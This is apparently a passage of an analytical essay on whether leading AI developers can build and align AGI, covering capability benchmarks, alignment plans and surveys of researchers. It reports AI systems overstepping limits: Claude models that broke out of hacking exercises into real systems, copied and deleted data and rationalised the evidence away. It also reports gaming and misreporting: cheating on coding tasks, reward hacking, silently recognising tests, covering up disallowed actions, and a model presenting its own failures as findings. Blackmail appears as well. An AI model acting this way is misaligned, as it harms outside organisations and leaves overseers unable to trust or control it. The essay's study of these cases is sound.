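where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With *b* = 1, chosen only for illustration, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take two and a half hours.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

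In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This is strong evidence against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, and a model that could not recover from its mistakes would hardly ever finish one. The result doesn't bear on his argument about world models, because software tasks take place almost entirely in text.

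The exact number of hours is less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. The early doublings therefore required little improvement in ability, which makes the recent ones more impressive.

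METR has also tested models on tasks that need judgement, where they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. Kapoor told the magazine that the shortfall did not surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Progress on judgement seems slower and harder to measure, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier they had been clearly below it.

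The performance of AI agents in the developers' own research is a rougher test. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it published figures on how its agents do on real research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models.

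In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks such figures discredit the famous charts. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he puts the METR-style estimate at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about twelve minutes. Apparently, an agent can fail a fifth of twelve-minute jobs and still finish nearly half of three-hour ones.

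Naam's METR-style figures are extrapolated from a different index, and some of what employees ask for may be impossible. Even so, a gap this large supports Narayanan and Kapoor on benchmarks and Marcus on reliability. It is weaker evidence of what the method will eventually achieve, because an automated researcher that is very unreliable but cheap and fast may still speed up research.

METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check these findings well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent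 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

If the finding is right, language models could lead to AGI even if LeCun is correct that they cannot become AGI themselves. A developer whose language models double the speed of research would find the missing design sooner.

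### New mathematics and unfamiliar games

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof alarmed many people in the industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

A smaller result shows more clearly what the models add. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are only two apart, like 11 and 13, but they have proved this only for larger gaps. For more than a decade, the best proven gap was 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model then helped reduce it to 186. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps, part of which nobody had managed to change for over 80 years.

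These results are strong evidence against the premise that language models can only rearrange what is close to their training data, since no training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most human mathematics recombines known techniques, so the objection that these proofs do the same is weak. Marcus has a better reply. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because software such as the proof-checking language Lean can verify every step, so a model can fail a thousand times, keep the one attempt that works and learn from the result. That software is also symbolic, as he recommended. This method doesn't help with work that can't be checked automatically, and LeCun can add that number theory requires no knowledge of the physical world, such as how cups fall off tables.

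ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's puzzles, tested his premise more directly. It puts the player into small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games test efficient learning in a new situation, which is almost exactly what Chollet meant by intelligence. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, while OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

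OpenAI ran the test with its own software, which changed two settings. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, objected that the older models in OpenAI's chart had worked under less favourable conditions. The comparison may therefore be unfair. MindStudio also reported that the ARC Prize team does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence. Even so, the claim that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar problems looks wrong as a general rule, and Chollet's case now rests on his test about easy tasks.

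### Easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to write such tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of several older models got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people solved the original version. They then wrote close variants of each question, which left 544 questions in 136 families of four, and gave them to 18 newer models.

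The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or sixteen in a row. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra fell to 92.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, and the weakest model fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

The pattern of errors fits Marcus's view well. A model that failed one question usually solved nearly identical ones, so it had the ability but applied it unreliably. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of the question and missed the detail the researchers had changed. Some weaknesses were common to nearly every model. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that developers who use the same method produce models with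 some of the same weaknesses.

The results also partly support LeCun, since 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. More reasoning barely helped with images. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions when switched from high to low reasoning effort, but only 3.1 on visual ones. Yet vision does not look like a fixed limit. On the sixteen-answer measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5% on visual questions in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

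People did not do especially well either. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions that survived the selection correctly, even though the selection had removed the questions people found hardest. If a person's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time (0.908^4), even with a single attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly, so the exam does not show that people are more dependable than the best models. People and models also made different mistakes. People were worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always get right, and good at counting objects, which models often get wrong.

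By Chollet's test, AGI had not quite arrived by November 2026. Researchers could still write easy questions that the best models sometimes got wrong, but they had to filter for them, and those models missed only a few.

### Ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, took a more practical approach by asking models to do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. A manager would still have sent back every piece, so meeting 65% of the requirements is far from doing 65% of the job.

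In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but drew a graph too cluttered to read. But Epoch had to drop one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that work.

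A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that six models, including the newest, still fell short of the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

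This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about benchmarks, because two models with nearly the same index score differed widely at actual work. It also shows that these models were not yet AGI, if AGI has to match people across most intellectual tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" is a fair description of a system that can do original research but misjudges which of its own results matter.

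For the sceptical claim, though, the change in score matters more than the score itself. If the two rounds were comparable, Claude Fable rose from 65% to 82% in a single version, while OpenAI's model did not improve. One would not expect a method that had reached its limit to produce Claude Fable's gain. None of the four arguments predicted that judgement would be the main weakness either, although Narayanan and Kapoor came closest.

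### The leaders and the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that the ranking depends on the test:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index of benchmark scores | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Claude Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra: 61.2 | Claude Fable 5.1: 65.7 |
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |
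| Easy questions, sixteen right answers in a row | GPT-6.2 Astra: 92.4% | Claude Fable 5.2: 73.7% |

Different models also lead in different subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a record mathematics score for OpenAI's model but puts Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Google is in the same group, since its Gemini 4 Neon came third on the easy questions with 85.8%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and considered Gemini 4 Neon a big improvement but still overrated.

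The other developers are further back. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and in December the best Chinese models with freely downloadable weights were still some months behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a seven-month lag means a follower's horizon is about a quarter of the leader's (2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8). A customer can therefore do much less with the follower's model today, though seven months is a small difference in when a developer might reach AGI.

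How much the gap matters depends on whether current methods can reach AGI, which the sceptics doubt. If they can, a follower that keeps its seven-month lag will get there seven months after the leaders, unless the leaders' models speed up their research so much that nobody can keep up. If the methods have a ceiling, the leaders will reach it first and the followers will then catch up. A company with a different design, such as LeCun's, would then have better prospects than its size suggests. Meta, xAI and Mistral could also benefit from a ceiling, but only if they can afford to keep competing until the leaders reach it.

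The strong form of the claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have poor prospects of building AGI is now hard to defend. Two of its main premises, that errors must accumulate and that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems, have proved false. The models are still unreliable and have weak judgement, and either problem could keep them short of AGI for years, but both have been shrinking. It is more plausible that the developers behind these three won't build AGI first, but much less plausible that they never will.

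## Whether the developers can make it safe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well build AGI, so the more important meaning of "unlikely to succeed" is that they will build something very capable and fail to align it.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known version of the charge in their 2025 book. Its eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", criticises the companies' plans. In outline, the book's argument is:

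1. Developers do not write an AI's motives. They train a huge network until it behaves well, and nobody can tell from the result what it wants.
2. Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in training. The ones that actually develop will be complicated, nearly impossible to predict and very unlikely to match human ones.
3. A superintelligence would have options that no earlier system had. With almost any such motives, it would find better uses for the world's resources than keeping people alive.
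4. People could not stop it. Engineers can therefore test their methods only on systems too weak to win, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to win.
5. Engineers rarely get something this hard right the first time unless they understand it thoroughly, and nobody understands AI minds that well.
6. None of the companies' plans would supply the missing understanding.
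7. Building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would therefore kill everyone.

For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that early humans had appetites that led them to healthy meals on the savannah, so they might have looked as though they cared about eating healthily. Once people had the technology to make Oreos, the same appetites led them to Oreos. Similarly, a model that seems friendly in situations like those in its training might have drives that lead it to behave differently once it can invent things for itself.

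The fifth step introduces the comparison to alchemy. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from the wrecks, according to another supplement entry, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* Alignment researchers can't learn that way from a superintelligence, because nobody would survive the first failure.

The argument depends mostly on its second and fourth steps. If training can produce good motives, the developers may not need a deep theory, and if they can correct bad motives later, they don't have to be right the first time.

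### Impossible, or merely bungled

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the companies would mishandle even a safety method that worked. They argue that companies are often incompetent at whatever isn't central to their profits, and they give banks as an example. The man who wrote the US guidelines recommending gibberish passwords apologised for them in 2017, but in 2025 banks full of security experts still required such passwords. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when OpenAI gave ChatGPT agents access to email in 2025, outsiders quickly got the agents to leak people's private messages.

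Whether a workable safety method exists is a separate question from whether developers would apply it properly, and the two problems call for different remedies. If no method could work, even the most careful company would fail, and the only safe course would be to stop. If developers are likely to mishandle a method that could work, then auditors, regulators and more time could all help. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that a workable method will exist in time and, if it does, a 50% chance that a developer would apply it properly. The chance of success is then 20%, and flawless management would raise it only to 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the first figure close to zero, so they don't expect better management to help much.

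The same division explains much of the disagreement about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems are well beyond that reach.

A developer's failure to make its AI safe can result from carelessness rather than the impossibility of the task. In 2025 xAI instructed its Grok model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a sign that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. It does show that xAI didn't know how. But its rivals use much the same methods and have mostly avoided such grotesque failures, so carelessness probably explains a good part of it.

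### What the developers plan to do

The developers have several partial measures. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference shows how much the model contributes. If it contributes too much, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic adopted very strong biological safeguards because of concerning results in such trials, and that it has blocked possible attempts at misuse. These tests show how much damage a model could do, but they don't change its motives.

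Training on written principles is meant to change a model's motives. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's researchers develop training methods and data to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and try to work out Claude's ideal personality. The company describes that personality in a document it calls a constitution. In the original 2022 version of the method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers makes the model more likely to answer that way unprompted.

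A model might learn only the approved answers, but there is some evidence that developers can do better. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* reports that alignment training carries over to new situations when it teaches models, in varied contexts, why they should do something and not only what to do. A model that has learned a reason can apply it to a case its developers never thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a model can also learn to recite reasons, and that experiments on weak systems can't rule this out for strong ones.

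The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to say how developers might get past that problem. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, proposed four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour in those situations.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until one can predict what it will do when going rogue could succeed.
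4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith accepts much of the book's fourth step, since he agrees that researchers can't safely rehearse the situation that matters most. He hopes that a good enough science of how AI behaviour generalises will make the rehearsal unnecessary. But this science is a large part of the understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing, and Carlsmith describes how to get it without claiming that anyone has it. Three months later he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

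Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might provide some evidence of whether developers can make AI safe. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, processes them and turns the results back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates the numbers in the middle into readable text. Auditors used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

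The main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was once to take models apart into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going well enough that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on it. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

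These decisions support the alchemy comparison. A full account of how models work was about the closest thing the companies had to a chemistry, and two leading teams have made it a lower priority. But this is partly because the practical work has become urgent. Lindsey writes that the team is needed to investigate misbehaviour by current models, and that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. A tool can also be useful without a complete theory behind it, as aspirin was for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

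### Using AI to do alignment research

For superintelligence, the companies mainly hope to have AI systems work out how to align their successors. OpenAI built its Superalignment team around this idea in 2023. The team broke up the following year, but the idea persisted. Altman and Pachocki expect to need help from AI to make enough progress, and Carlsmith gives automated research a central role.

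Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, considers this a bad plan whatever the technical details. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, he argues that the companies are admitting the problem is too hard for them. He says they don't know how hard it is, and they propose to solve it with a technique nobody has ever used.

The first half of this objection now looks weak. Mathematicians couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, until AI helped. Other problems that are too hard for people alone may also be solvable with AI, and handing them over needn't be an admission of defeat. The second half is much stronger. Anyone can use software to check a mathematical proof, but not to check whether a plan for aligning a superintelligence would work. Alignment also requires the kind of judgement-heavy research that AI does worst.

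Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could tell a correct solution from a flawed one, or an honest one from a trap, when experts can't agree on which human proposals are any good. A developer could keep asking an AI for better plans until it could no longer find a mistake, but the last plan might just be too complicated for anyone to see its flaws. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

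Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment and then moved to Anthropic, answered an earlier form of these objections in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating research is generally easier than producing it. He also thought an AI would not have to be superintelligent to be useful, since systems about as good as human researchers could do a lot of work and then help align slightly better ones. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any useful system must be dangerous, but it is less reassuring about the whole chain of systems. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning the next, ten generations would all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The real odds would be better if later systems caught earlier mistakes, and worse if a slightly misaligned system deliberately passed on its faults.

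Paul Christiano, who pioneered the use of human feedback to train language models and recently joined OpenAI's board, is only partly hopeful about this plan. In an interview he gave as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a high score without doing what the grader wanted. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution as they rapidly improve one another.

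If the approaches were independent, Christiano's estimate would be less bleak than it sounds, because three approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6^3). But most of them assume that researchers can learn how a strong system will behave by studying weaker ones, and if that is wrong, those approaches will fail together.

In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to last less than a month. Even a large number of very fast AI researchers might struggle to meet that deadline, particularly if people have to read what they write.

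### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject almost all of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work, so the argument implies that their own business could kill everyone. Their most serious objections are to the two steps the argument depends on most.

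They first dispute the claim that an AI's motives will be strange and unpredictable. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it should control the result much more closely. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison than evolution. Someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

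This weakens the comparison with evolution, but precise control over a network helps only if the developers reward what they actually want. A company that rewards a model for finishing its tasks may get one that pursues that goal and gives little weight to how it does so. The company could deeply regret that result even though it is what the training rewarded.

Barnett and colleagues also say that the book offers no real evidence of alien motives. Its supplement lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok praising Hitler. They reply that all of this behaviour is rare and distinctly human. Human motives can still be dangerous, however, and one commenter who agreed with the essay on this point said that AI with such motives would be a separate problem that needs its own argument.

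Their complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence about its motives, since its makers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody trained the co-worker to bring cookies. Still, if good behaviour counts for almost nothing and bad behaviour counts as confirmation, no observation of current models could count against the theory.

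Their other main objection is to the claim that engineers get only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to gain power gradually, with a long stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Microsoft is in a similar position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during this stage, just as they made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment.

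Yudkowsky and Soares reply that how fast a captive dragon grows matters little if it will roast its owners once it is fully grown. Barnett and colleagues fairly point out that nobody has any data on dragons. The underlying disagreement is about whether a system too weak to win a rebellion behaves as it would if it could win. If it does, gradual progress gives developers plenty of chances to notice bad motives. But if a misaligned system behaves well until rebelling would be to its advantage, developers would find little to fix at any intermediate stage.

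Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think superintelligence needs no special plan, because ordinary testing and correction will be enough, so they don't defend the companies' plans for it. The companies don't claim that ordinary methods will be enough, so Mechanize is more confident about alignment than the developers who would have to achieve it.

Readers of the essay also argued about money. One found it hard to trust a case for AI from people whose business is to speed it up. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would probably lose its donors if he announced that the risk was low. A third thought this was modest by industry standards and that success at Mechanize would probably make Barnett a billionaire. Both sides have a financial stake, so it makes more sense to look at what has happened since the essay appeared.

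### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A fourth case emerged in August. Anthropic examined the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

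All four happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave it access to the real internet.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
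| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept saying in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz, the company also told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a description it later walked back. By September it had decided that the models were misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

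Mythos 5 behaved worst. When researchers reran parts of its attack with clearer signs that the targets were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model seemed to behave better because it stopped by itself, but it kept going in most reruns.

Developers' mistakes played a large part in these cases. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes a similar view of OpenAI's case. He considers the company negligent and compares its conduct to putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation contest.

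But bad management can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a wrong setting was not to blame. Even in the misconfigured exercises, a well-aligned model would have stopped as the evidence accumulated.

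The incidents don't support the book's picture of alien motives. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide anything. A model that convinces itself nobody will get hurt because it wants to finish its job is behaving in a very human way, much as Barnett and colleagues would have predicted. But the lack of concealment may not be typical, because Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other systems.

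However, the incidents fit the first step of the book's argument well. Anthropic had the models, the training data and complete records of what happened, but couldn't find a single root cause. Its interpretability tools only "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because nobody had thought to try an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

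Anthropic's follow-up is some of the best evidence for learning by trial and error. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the improvement, and in its experiments, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Developers can evidently make this kind of misbehaviour less common without a theory of minds, but they can't yet get rid of it. The newer models also always said that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would act in a real case.

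Trial and error also depends on noticing the errors. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A seven-month delay is embarrassing when a model can break into a few systems, but it might be far too long if a model could copy itself elsewhere or sabotage its successors' training.

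Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that safety and capability need not conflict, because stronger models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They concede that stronger models can do more harm when they fail. If a new model fails half as often but does ten times as much damage per failure, the expected damage is five times as great.

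### What the companies' own researchers admit

Some damaging testimony about the companies' plans comes from their own staff. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said, speaking for himself, that nobody can yet align such systems dependably and that researchers instead have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that both were responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon.

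Hubinger would probably know if there were a plan, and he has little to gain by denying that one exists, especially while his employer, Anthropic, is preparing to sell shares to the public. By "plan" he presumably means something the company has good reason to think would work. Anthropic clearly has a plan in the looser sense of a list of research projects and a hope that AI will help with them.

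Hubinger worries about future systems more than present ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he posted as evhub, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over those of an average person. He wrote this before the break-ins, but he still called the risk from current models "low" after them, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

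Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have come to doubt that releasing their strongest internal models would be safe. This is weaker evidence about alignment, since a perfectly obedient model might be unsafe to release if criminals could use it. Most of the admissions from named people come from Anthropic, but its staff may just be more willing to make them, so this doesn't mean the company is further from a solution than OpenAI or Google.

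The charge that developers have no workable plan for aligning a superintelligence is therefore very well supported, since a person responsible for producing the plan agrees with it. The book's stronger claim, that no method like today's could work, is still unproven. It depends on AI systems having motives much stranger than any seen in 2026, or faults that stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. Developers might be able to manage an AGI only a little more capable than current models with the methods they have, provided they set up their tests properly. But they intend to use that AGI to build much stronger systems, and for those they are relying on research that nobody has done yet.

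## What the builders say they believe about the danger

Hubinger and Marks, who admitted that nobody at Anthropic can yet align a superintelligence, also said that the people building AI are afraid of it. If most builders share that fear, the charge that they are not worried is false in the stated-belief sense of concern, whatever they then do about it. But "builders" can mean four groups of people, and commentators often quote evidence about one group as if it described another:

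- Published AI researchers mostly work at universities, and few of them have helped to train a leading model.
- AI safety specialists study how AI could go wrong, and many chose the work because they were already worried.
- The developers' staff number in the tens of thousands and include recruiters and salespeople as well as scientists.
- Chief executives and founders are few, but journalists quote them far more than anyone else.

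### What published researchers expect

The best-known survey of published researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five major AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered payment and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

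Each respondent received one of three questions, picked at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 41% |

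Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely to do so than AI advances overall. Yet the median answer was 10% among people asked about loss of control and 5% among those asked about AI advances in general. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People like round numbers, and the share answering 10% or above was only four percentage points higher among those asked about loss of control, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

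Even so, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones if AI could do every task better than people. Of those optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70%. But 55% thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. For the next five years, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster.

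Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis.

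He is probably right about the risk analysis. The built-in assumption matters less, because it applies to the question about long-run outcomes, not the three in the table. On that question, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. More people answered 10% or above when the question included no assumption.

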